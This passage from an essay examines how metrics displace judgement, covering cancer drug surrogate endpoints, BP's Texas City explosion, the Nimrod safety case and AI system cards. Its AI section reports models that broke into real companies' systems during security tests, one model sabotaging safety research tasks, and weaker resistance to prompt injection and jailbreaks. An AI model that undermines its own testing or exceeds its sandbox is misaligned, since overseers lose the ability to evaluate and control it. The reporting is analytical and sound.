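The number of people the drugs killed outside the trials is uncertain. Gøtzsche and colleagues give an estimate of about 50,000 deaths a year in the United States at the peak of anti-arrhythmic drug use. Any such estimate requires extending the trial's results to other drugs and patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent reappraisal, accepts the trial's findings but argues that doctors have since applied them to many kinds of heart disease that it didn't study.

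### What later trials found about cancer drugs

Estimating how often surrogates mislead requires looking beyond a single disaster. In *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad (2024) reviewed every cancer drug approval the FDA granted between September 2006 and January 2023 and searched for later evidence on survival. Each approval covers one use of a drug, so a single drug can have several.

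| Evidence on survival | Approvals |
|---|---|
| The FDA approved the drug because it extended survival | 87 |
| Approved on a surrogate; a later trial showed longer survival | 38 |
| Approved on a surrogate; later trials have not shown longer survival | 109 |
| Approved on a surrogate; nobody has tested survival | 130 |
| Withdrawn from the market | 28 |
| Total | 392 |

Only 22% of approvals were based on survival. Of the 147 surrogate-based approvals that researchers later tested, 109, or 74%, have yet to show a benefit. Elbaz and colleagues used a fairly generous standard, counting one positive randomised trial as enough to show a benefit even if others failed. But a trial that doesn't show longer survival doesn't prove that the drug makes no difference. It may have been too small, or patients in the comparison group may have taken the drug later.

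Gastrointestinal cancer drugs show a similar pattern. In *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs*, Jamal, Sahvan and colleagues (2025) found that 7 of 28 trials with a surrogate as their main endpoint showed a statistically significant gain in survival. Even among trials that made survival a main endpoint, the typical gain was only 2.1 months.

Counting approvals gives a drug taken by a few hundred people the same weight as one taken by tens of thousands. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) counted patients instead. They studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, provided the company then runs a confirmatory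 trial. About 179,000 older Americans on Medicare received the drugs before the FDA made a final decision or the study period ended.

About 45% of these patients took a drug for a use in which it extends survival, 48% took one for a use in which it doesn't, and the rest took one for a use in which its effect on survival is unknown. Naci and colleagues combined the trial results with Medicare records in a model and estimated that early access had added 76,164 years of life. Three approvals, all for melanoma or lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the total.

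Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. American assessors usually consider $100,000 to $150,000 per year good value. The cost per year gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer, where 31,245 patients gained a total of 1,648 years, or less than three weeks each on average. Some of the breast cancer drugs did extend life, but more patients received them for uses with no survival benefit, because the FDA took an average of 36 months to settle the status of those uses, compared with 16 months for the uses that extended life.

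### The case for early approval

Naci and colleagues' estimate averages about five months of extra life per patient. A regulator who insisted on survival data would have denied that time to people who could not wait. Naci and colleagues cite imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, as one treatment whose early approval brought patients large gains in survival. They also report an industry-sponsored estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across the whole US population. This higher figure is less reliable because the study left out 47% of the eligible approvals and used some non-randomised evidence, but Naci and colleagues' own estimate covers only Medicare patients.

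Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* that the accelerated route has typically brought important drugs to market about three years sooner. They examined 102 accelerated approvals that the FDA later converted to regular approval. Drugs that extended survival took a median of 2.2 years to reach regular approval, compared with 3.7 years for the others. This faster confirmation makes early access look less valuable in studies like Naci's, because it leaves fewer patients who could only have had the drug through early approval.

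Patients also want a better quality of life. In Tibau and colleagues' sample, only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials showed a survival gain, but 14 of the 35 that reported on quality of life showed an improvement. Naci and colleagues, however, cite a finding that fewer than 5% of the cancer drugs the FDA approved between 2000 and 2020 improved quality of life.

Some surrogates have worked. After surgery for colon cancer, the time a patient lives without the disease returning predicts survival well, with a trial-level R² of 0.9 across 15 trials. Kemp and Prasad, critics of surrogates, call this one well validated. IQWiG agreed that the correlation was high but considered the validation studies too unreliable to show that the surrogate was valid. The complete disappearance of breast tumours after drug treatment predicts survival much less well, with an R² of only 0.24 in a pooled analysis of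 12 trials.

Survival data can also mislead, because doctors may switch patients in the comparison group to the new drug when their disease gets worse. This is called crossover. If the drug adds six months whenever a patient takes it, and everyone in the comparison group eventually does, both groups live equally long and the trial shows no benefit. Progression-free survival avoids this problem because researchers record it before the switch.

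A lack of crossover can distort the result in the opposite direction. van de Weerdt, Duits and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, reviewed trials that tested earlier use of prostate cancer drugs already known to extend life in late disease. Everyone in the comparison groups should therefore have received one of these drugs when their cancer progressed, but in the seven trials with usable figures, between 14% and 71% of them never did. Those patients probably died sooner than they would have with proper care, which made early treatment look better than it was. Whether crossover makes a survival result more or less accurate depends on whether the drug has already been shown to work in later disease.

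Surrogates have their own measurement problems. In three trials, the cancer drug everolimus delayed progression but didn't extend survival. Jamal and colleagues suggest that the delay may have been partly an illusion, because researchers lost track of 35% of patients on the drug before their cancer progressed, compared with 20% of the others. If side effects drove the frailest patients out of the trials, those who remained would have made the drug look better.

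### Untested drugs and surrogates that confirm surrogates

The 109 approvals with no survival benefit so far are poor evidence of displacement, though they are the figure critics are most likely to quote. In each case somebody did the harder work of running a randomised trial that reported survival. The results suggest that the surrogates predicted survival poorly, which is a problem of validity.

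The 130 approvals for which nobody has tested survival are better evidence. The FDA based 108 of them on trials in which every patient received the drug. Such a trial can show that the drug shrinks tumours, since tumours rarely shrink without treatment, but without a comparison group it can't show whether the drug helps patients live longer. Approval may also make a later comparison harder to run, because patients who can get the drug from their own doctor have less reason to join a trial that might give them something else. The maker of infigratinib, a drug for a rare bile duct cancer, withdrew it after struggling to recruit patients for its confirmatory trials, although few people have this cancer in any case.

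Confirmatory trials should fill this gap, but they can use surrogates too. Elbaz and colleagues point out that the FDA may accept progression-free survival as confirmation of a drug it approved based on response rate. Naci and colleagues studied 90 uses, 51 of which the FDA had moved from provisional to regular approval by late 2024. Only 25 of these had evidence of longer survival, and the FDA had moved the other 26 on surrogates alone.

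Survival evidence can also have little effect on approvals once it exists. Kemp and Prasad describe 36 cancer drug approvals based on surrogate endpoints. In 18 of these cases, the drug did not extend life in later trials. Seventeen of those 18 also had no clear benefit for quality of life, yet regulators had withdrawn only one approval by 2017.

Companies have little financial reason to test whether their drugs extend survival. Naci and colleagues report that the price of a drug with accelerated approval doesn't rise when a confirmatory trial shows longer survival. In the multitask model, approval is a large bonus for the surrogate result, while the survival trial earns almost nothing extra and risks an unfavorable result. Germany is stricter. Companies there may present results on an unvalidated surrogate, but the committee that assesses new drugs doesn't count them as proof of added benefit,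 according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*. British assessors have been more flexible. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 18 appraisals of cancer drugs and found that only 6 of 37 surrogates came with any measure of how closely they tracked the final outcome.

It is harder to show that surrogates caused survival testing to decline. Overall survival was the main endpoint in 49% of randomised cancer trials between 1995 and 2004 and in 36% between 2005 and 2009, while the share using progression-free survival or similar measures rose from 26% to 43%. Better treatment might explain part of this shift, because survival trials take longer when patients live longer.

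The number of trials measuring survival can also rise while their share falls. Among the gastrointestinal cancer trials that Jamal and colleagues studied, the share with survival as a main endpoint fell from 65% before 2015 to 56% afterwards, but the number rose from 11 to 28. Over the same period, trials that relied only on surrogates rose from 6 to 22. How much evidence the surrogates displaced depends on what would have happened to the drugs in those 22 trials without the quicker route. The surrogates displaced a good deal if the drugs would have gone through survival trials, but very little if companies would never have developed them. In the second case, patients gained some drugs that work and others that don't.

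## Accident inquiries: injury rates, major hazards and a safety case that failed

Cancer trials record enough deaths for researchers to compare a surrogate measure with survival. A refinery may run for decades without a disaster, so nobody can check its safety figures against disasters in the same way. After a major accident, however, investigators can read the budgets, emails and bonus plans from the years before it, and their reports contain some of the most detailed evidence on how managers use a safety metric.

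### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed into an old disposal drum, shot out of a stack open to the air, and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15 contractors, all in or near temporary office trailers, the nearest of which BP had placed 121 feet from the drum.

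The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces the accident to decisions made over many years. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, called a similar drum at the refinery unsafe but later withdrew the citation. In 2002 BP engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapour, but the company chose a cheaper option. The stack released flammable material eight times before the explosion, and the refinery investigated at most two of these releases as safety incidents.

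Refineries distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers falls, vehicle accidents and other events that usually hurt one person, while process safety covers leaks, fires and explosions, which are rarer and can kill many people at once. Seat belts and harnesses don't stop a corroded pipe from leaking, so a company can get better at personal safety while its process safety declines.

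### What the bonuses counted

BP's bonus plan for the refinery gave cost a weight of 50% and safety a weight of 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure in the plan was the recordable injury rate, which counts injuries that need more than first aid. BP included deaths in its version of the rate, but a death counted the same as a cut that needed stitches. Managers also had individual performance contracts, in which health, safety and environmental measures typically made up less than 20% of the total. The safety measures covered deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents but not process safety.

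In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business. That March, a pipe had ruptured and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. An inspector had recommended in 2003 that the piping be examined, but nobody examined it. A contractor had died in a fall in May, and in September hot water and steam killed two workers.

BP's senior executives considered intervening at Texas City. According to the company's vice-president for health and safety in refining, they decided against it because injury rates had improved. This account is the most direct evidence in the inquiry that the metric changed a decision. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

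Many staff were less confident. Consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 and reported that fear of a catastrophe was exceptionally high. Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. The consultants thought this was because injuries counted for or against managers while they were still in the job, whereas the consequences of neglected equipment might come after they had left. The multitask model predicts this kind of neglect. Rapid turnover would make it worse, and the refinery had had nine plant managers since 1997.

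A change to the bonus formula at BP's Texas City refinery provides a rough test of the theory. Audits and accident investigations produce lists of repairs and other process safety actions. In 2003, BP stopped counting the share of these actions that the refinery completed towards bonuses. Completion fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager noted that the fall had followed the change. Other pressures were also growing in those years, so the formula may not have been the only cause.

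### What the budget record shows

In 2002 BP's own analysts examined why the refinery was in such poor condition. They found these cuts:

| Type of spending | Period | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| All capital spending | 1992–2000 | 84% |
| Capital spending on health, safety, the environment and safe operation | 1992–2002 | 78% |
| Fixed costs | 1992–1999 | 52% |
| Maintenance | 1990s | 41% |

The analysts blamed the refinery's problems on reduced maintenance. Much of the decline happened under Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999, so BP's bonus plan can't have caused that part.

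BP also demanded a 25% cost cut after the merger and another 25% cut for 2005, although the refinery had just made more than $1 billion in profit. The head of the refinery got less than half of the second cut restored. In 2004 managers also aimed to cut maintenance spending by 25%, because figures from the benchmarking firm Solomon Associates showed that similar refineries spent less. A plant catching up on neglected repairs will look expensive in such a comparison. Texas City also ranked last of 29 Gulf Coast refineries in Solomon's figures for the share of time its equipment was available to run.

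Cost-cutting therefore explains most of the fall in maintenance. The injury rate seems only to have reassured executives who might otherwise have reversed the cuts. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker, similarly found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. The Chemical Safety Board blamed cost-cutting directly. The Baker Panel, whose terms of reference barred it from assigning blame, lacked the information to say whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety, but it concluded that BP had not always provided enough.

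BP had other figures that might have worried its executives:

| Texas City | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks and other losses of containment | 399 | 607 |
| Process safety actions completed | 95% | 79% |
| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 | 1,788 |

The refinery's backlog of overdue inspections fell from 8,050 in 2000 even as leaks increased, although the inspection figures are incomplete and leave out whole piping systems. Someone arguing that process safety was improving could have cited the smaller backlog as evidence.

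Leaks are as easy to count as injuries, so BP's problem was partly that it attached rewards to one countable metric and almost none to the others. The Baker Panel recommended a broader set of process safety indicators. These can warn of trouble, but people still have to interpret them. Staff at Texas City reviewed the hazards of the unit that later exploded and marked overfilling the tower as not credible. A higher completion rate for hazard reviews would not have corrected that judgement.

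Counting can also mislead people about the response to an accident. By March 2025, recipients had satisfactorily addressed 25 of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 26 recommendations on Texas City, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). Yet the Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) refers to a later fatal release and fire at the Toledo refinery in Ohio, one of the five refineries the Baker Panel had examined.

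### Refineries with the same bonuses and no explosion

Investigators can establish what managers knew and when, but they can't learn from a single accident how many companies rewarded the same metric and had no disaster. The Baker Panel believed that other refiners also relied too heavily on injury rates. If most of them did, the practice was not enough on its own to cause an explosion, and only a comparison with refiners that didn't would show how much it raised the risk. Hindsight can also make warnings seem more significant than they were, because plants that never explode may have files full of alarming memos too.

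None of BP's five US refineries had process safety targets in its performance contracts, but the refineries differed greatly. Workers at Cherry Point, in Washington State, tended to have the most positive view of process safety. The small Toledo refinery had 99 losses of containment in 2005, while Carson, in California, had 17, and Cherry Point and Whiting had fewer. Local conditions evidently mattered a great deal. The panel nevertheless found significant problems at all five refineries, as one would expect if BP's system did some harm everywhere. It made no findings about other companies, so it could not compare these refineries with any under a different system.

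Injury rates also influenced which workplaces the regulator inspected. After an explosion killed 23 people at a chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989, OSHA said it would stop setting inspection priorities on injury rates alone and take account of the risk of catastrophe. But between then and the 2005 explosion, it did only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that OSHA's focus on workplaces with high injury rates had reduced its attention to rare disasters. This looks like displacement at a public agency with no bonus at stake, though OSHA also had few inspectors trained for complex process safety work.

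### How noisy injury rates are

American employers report recordable injuries per 200,000 hours, roughly the time that 100 full-time employees work in a year. A site with two injuries in a million hours has a rate of

2 × 200,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.4

Two injuries in a million hours give a very imprecise estimate of a site's underlying injury rate. If injuries happen independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A site averaging only 0.24 injuries per million hours would still have two or more 2.5% of the time, and a site averaging 7.2 would have two or fewer 2.5% of the time. Dividing both averages by five converts them to rates per 200,000 hours and gives a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 1.4, roughly a thirtyfold range.

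If the site's true rate stays at 0.4 and its staff work a million hours a year, it will have no injuries in about one year in seven and four or more in about one year in seven. Managers could receive a bonus after a year with no injuries and a reprimand after a year with four, even though nothing about the site had changed.

In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) analysed 17 years of data covering over a trillion hours of work. They concluded that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random. Injuries still have causes, but a manager can usually learn very little from a rise or fall in the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). The researchers consider it statistically invalid, in nearly every practical circumstance, to use the rate to compare companies, projects or teams.

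They also advise against reporting the rate to even one decimal place unless it covers at least 300 million hours of work, according to the construction magazine ENR. A rough calculation supports this. At a rate of 1, a company would have 1,500 injuries in that time, and the 95% interval for the rate would be about 0.95 to 1.05. Texas City had about 2,600 workers on site in March 2005, including contractors, and would have needed almost 60 years to reach 300 million hours.

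Even a perfectly precise injury rate would not have solved BP's problem, because it would leave out corroded pipes. Hallowell and colleagues found no discernible association between the injury rate and deaths, so the rate seems to be a poor proxy even for fatal accidents in general. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023), in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, suggest assessing the controls on dangerous sources of energy instead. Such an assessment is still a metric, but it is more closely tied to the hazards that kill people.

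An excellent injury record also preceded the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which Holmström discussed in his Nobel lecture. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and from Transocean, which owned the drilling rig, were on board, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. That evening the well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 people. The crew had accepted a pressure test even though its results suggested that the well wasn't sealed. Transocean later told its shareholders that, judged by its incident rates, 2010 had been its best year for safety. The visitors got no warning about the well from the injury record, though this doesn't show that the crew neglected the well because of that record.

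### The Nimrod safety case

Arguments about major hazards can fail too, although these accidents might suggest that companies should rely on them instead of injury rates. The Royal Air Force had such an argument for its Nimrod patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most likely started when escaped fuel reached a hot-air duct.

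The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written the first two parts of the aircraft's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team had written the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

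Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed. The flying record was an especially poor guide to equipment added later, such as the refuelling system.

When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for more work. Haddon-Cave found that its representatives had given the customer, the ministry's team, the impression that the task was complete. QinetiQ, the independent reviewer, supported the work without reading BAE's reports, and the ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards inadequately. None of the three made sure that somebody had understood the danger.

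Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise", in a passage quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). Producing the document had become the goal, much as Rae and Provan would expect when an organization has to demonstrate safety to outsiders. No injury rate or other metric had displaced the safety argument. Someone checking only whether the Nimrod had a safety case would have found one, endorsed by an independent adviser.

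Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists his six principles for writing them: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. The "home-grown" principle addresses a weakness of the Nimrod case, since people who operate and maintain an aircraft are more likely to know where fuel leaks than a contractor working from drawings. In a 2013 speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, Haddon-Cave said the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, and he praised the new Military Aviation Authority for carrying them out.

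### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who served on the Baker Panel, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016), she argues that they invite confirmation bias. She would rather have engineers try to show that a system is unsafe. The Nimrod safety case is a good example of the problem, because the people who wrote it began with the conclusion that the aircraft was safe. Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar criticism of safety cases for AI.

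Regulators may share the bias. In a 2014 thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae summarized Leveson's view that a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of the people who wrote it, when the regulator should be their adversary. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, replied by asking why, if confirmation bias is such a serious problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer from it "in spades" (Ladkin, 2014).

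A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reported that assessors work in much the same way whether or not the rules require a safety case. Some companies submit the same case for the same equipment under both systems. The account is useful because the contributor knows the assessors, but anyone who shares their biases would have trouble noticing them.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, agree with the critics that confirmation bias is a credible risk, but reject the premise that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They add that people could ask the same questions about the value of any other safety activity. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and cites research showing that producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

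Some researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence an assurance argument deserves, which would give outsiders a number to compare. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of the proposed techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. The techniques' inventors usually supported them with an example that produced a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a historical study.

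An experiment that tests confirmation bias directly should be feasible. Researchers could plant known flaws in safety cases, as testers plant faults in programs for mutation testing. They could then ask some reviewers to confirm that each system is safe and others to show that it isn't. If Leveson is right, the second group should find more of the flaws.

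## AI system cards: what they measure and what they conclude

AI companies publish system cards with their new models. A system card reports which tests the company ran, how the model did, and what the company concluded about the model's safety. Some of those conclusions follow from a score, while others rest on judgement.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short document giving a model's test results for different groups of people, so that a buyer could see, for example, whether software that detects smiling faces works equally well for each group. Cards have since become much longer. In Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), the software tester James Lyndsay found six pages of assessment in Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5, from June 2024, and more than 200 in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, from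 April 2026.

Companies also differ in how much they publish. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major cards in a newsletter, reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Anthropic published 150 pages on that model in late 2025, while Google gave only a brief overview of its tests of Gemini 3 Pro. He complained that both companies described tests but withheld the results. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, runs to about 28,000 words. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 cards from nine companies, reduces each one to a trading card, which in GPT-6 Astra's case shows a capability rating of 99.

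### What fills the pages

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, has 193 pages. Its contents list gives this breakdown:

| Part of the card | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks, such as weapons and runaway AI research | 23 | 12% |
| Cybersecurity | 16 | 8% |
| Responses to harmful requests, child safety, bias | 17 | 9% |
| Safety when the model acts as an agent | 10 | 5% |
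| Alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as intended | 41 | 21% |
| The model's own welfare | 29 | 15% |
| General capabilities | 43 | 22% |
| Summary, contents, introduction and appendix | 14 | 7% |

General capabilities get more space than any single safety topic, although the five safety parts together fill 107 pages. Most of those pages report tests. By a rough count, only eight pages on catastrophic risk have headings that indicate a conclusion or the reasoning behind one.

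The small share of argument in Anthropic's system cards is poor evidence that the company neglected the reasoning, because it publishes its fuller argument elsewhere. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 50 pages on the danger of misaligned models alone. A company could double the share of argument in its cards by moving pages into them from its risk report.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a different balance. It devotes about 23 pages to alignment and another 28 to whether people or other software could catch the model misbehaving, mainly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Those 28 pages concern how far other evidence can be trusted, though they would fall under test results in a page count.

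### A biology verdict and a self-improvement verdict

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones. The company calls these two capability thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. To reach CB-2, a model would have to replace the rare specialists whom a weapons programme would otherwise need to recruit.

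Some of the evidence comes from automated tests, and some comes from an exercise in which teams use the model to write a report on a scientific problem, such as one about viruses that infect bacteria, and graders assess the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes figures from the card for a later model, Mythos 5.2, that also cover Opus 5.5. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 8.4 working days to reproduce without Opus 5.5. No report by a team using any of the models scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

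The 8.4 days are somebody's estimate of how long other people would have needed, not a measurement. Anthropic also asked participants for their views, and 13 of the 16 people who worked on the virus problem with Mythos 5.2 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Such answers can be wrong, as they were when the Kenyan teachers reported setting more homework.

Anthropic based its verdict on Opus 5.5 mainly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, a model from another Anthropic line released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. Anthropic therefore released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as before.

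With Mythos 5.2, the graders' estimate rose from 8.4 to 15 working days, but the verdict stayed the same. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but asks what higher number would have changed it. If no number would have, the score has little weight in the decision, and outsiders have to trust the experts who made the decision. Those experts are then closer to Porter's French engineers than to the US Army Corps of Engineers.

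OpenAI's cards make it easier to see which tests are meant to inform its conclusions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 17 November 2026) covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. For each main danger, it separates the evaluations OpenAI used to assess a particular threshold from those it calls informational. One such danger is AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, for which OpenAI concluded that Astra met its "High" threshold and Sol did not (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

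| Step | Claude Opus 5.5 and new biological weapons | GPT-6.2 Astra and AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Automated tests; a graded exercise with teams of people | Evaluations listed for the "High" threshold |
| Score | Numerical, but the exercise turns experts' estimates into numbers | Numerical |
| Judgement | Expert opinion: the model has several of the disqualifying weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI's determination that Astra has reached the threshold |
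| Decision | Release with the existing biological safeguards | Release with stronger safeguards and monitoring |

Both companies released the model. OpenAI changed the conditions of release because Astra had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting this, but he doubts the extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

The OpenAI card also describes a case where a score had a more direct effect. After tests showed that both models had become easier to jailbreak (talk into breaking their safety rules), OpenAI changed which high-risk requests they refuse.

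Even when a threshold is a number set in advance, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was still far from replacing its researchers, and added that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. In early November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, who reports the estimate, strongly disagrees. The estimate is compatible with both positions because 1.9 is just short of a doubling, but the range extends well past it.

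### Whether a result could have stopped a release

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that by November 2025 at least 12 companies had published frameworks describing the tests and precautions they intended to use as their models became more capable. The companies therefore committed themselves in advance, but they can revise those commitments. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, lists revised thresholds for both AI research and new biological weapons.

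Test results have affected how companies release models. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a precaution.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra followed the same pattern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, with little human direction. Before the launch, OpenAI said it would initially limit the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. It then strengthened its protections and released the model on 3 September.

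Anthropic sells its strongest model in two forms. Claude Fable has extra safeguards and is available to everyone. Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted users can access it directly.

None of these cards describes a model that a company refused to release. But companies publish a card when they release a model, so a blocked model would usually have no card. Published cards are therefore poor evidence of how often companies block a release.

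Anthropic argues in the Opus 5 card that a model's exact position relative to a threshold matters less once suitable safeguards are in place, and that it may therefore discuss that position in less detail. This is sensible if the safeguards work, but whether they work is a harder question. How much reassurance "we found no critical jailbreak" provides depends on how thorough the search was.

### A verdict that moved without a score

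Anthropic's ratings of alignment risk are the strongest evidence that scores do not decide everything. In July the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Opus 5 as "very low". On 1 September its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the open internet. The company searched about 141,000 records to find the first three cases, missed a fourth, and later widened its search to 481 million.

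Three weeks after the rating changed, Opus 5.5 achieved the best result so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which scores a model's actions in simulated situations. The record score did not outweigh four incidents, and the rating stayed at "low". This is consistent with an organization treating the audit as one piece of evidence among several.

The audit had a more prominent place in the launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) gives the results in its opening paragraphs and calls the audit the most comprehensive alignment test the company runs. Franzen's VentureBeat report, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026), relays the claim that the model improved on nearly every measure across roughly 2,000 scenarios, which readers can repeat without knowing what any of the scenarios were.

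Verdicts in words can also be misreported. The summary of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave the alignment risk as "low", which was more cautious than the company's actual verdict of "very low" in the detailed section. Anthropic corrected the mistake on 25 June (Anthropic, 2026).

### Simula's comparison of cards

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined the same card in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Michael Riegler and five colleagues there compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google.

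Simula found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results, because they depend on internal testing software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. It also found that Anthropic disclosed bad news quietly, under a reassuring headline, which made it easy to miss. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. The model had also become worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and at handling conversations about self-harm.

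Simula also found similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. It credits Anthropic with saying more than its competitors about how its models compare with others and about contamination (when a model has seen the test questions during training). But it criticizes Anthropic for dropping some details about contamination, and for adding a safeguard that weakened the model on advanced tasks without telling users.

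Reading documents is a good way to learn whether outsiders could repeat a test, because readers can check whether the company has published the software and settings. It is less reliable for judging whether a headline is too reassuring, because careful readers may disagree about tone. "Seven times more likely" is also hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 7 in 1,000 is a different problem from a rise from 10% to 70%.

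The comparison can also penalize honesty. Simula's most damaging figure came from the card itself, and a company that never invited the institute to test its model would have had no such result to bury.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops being useful once nearly every model gets nearly everything right. Suppose one model gives safe answers to 97 of 100 dangerous requests and its successor to 98. Chance could easily produce that gap, even if the successor were slightly worse. Harder tests help only for a while. Leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test built from unfamiliar games, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. Free Systems lists a score of 99.9 on it for GPT-6 Astra, released that September.

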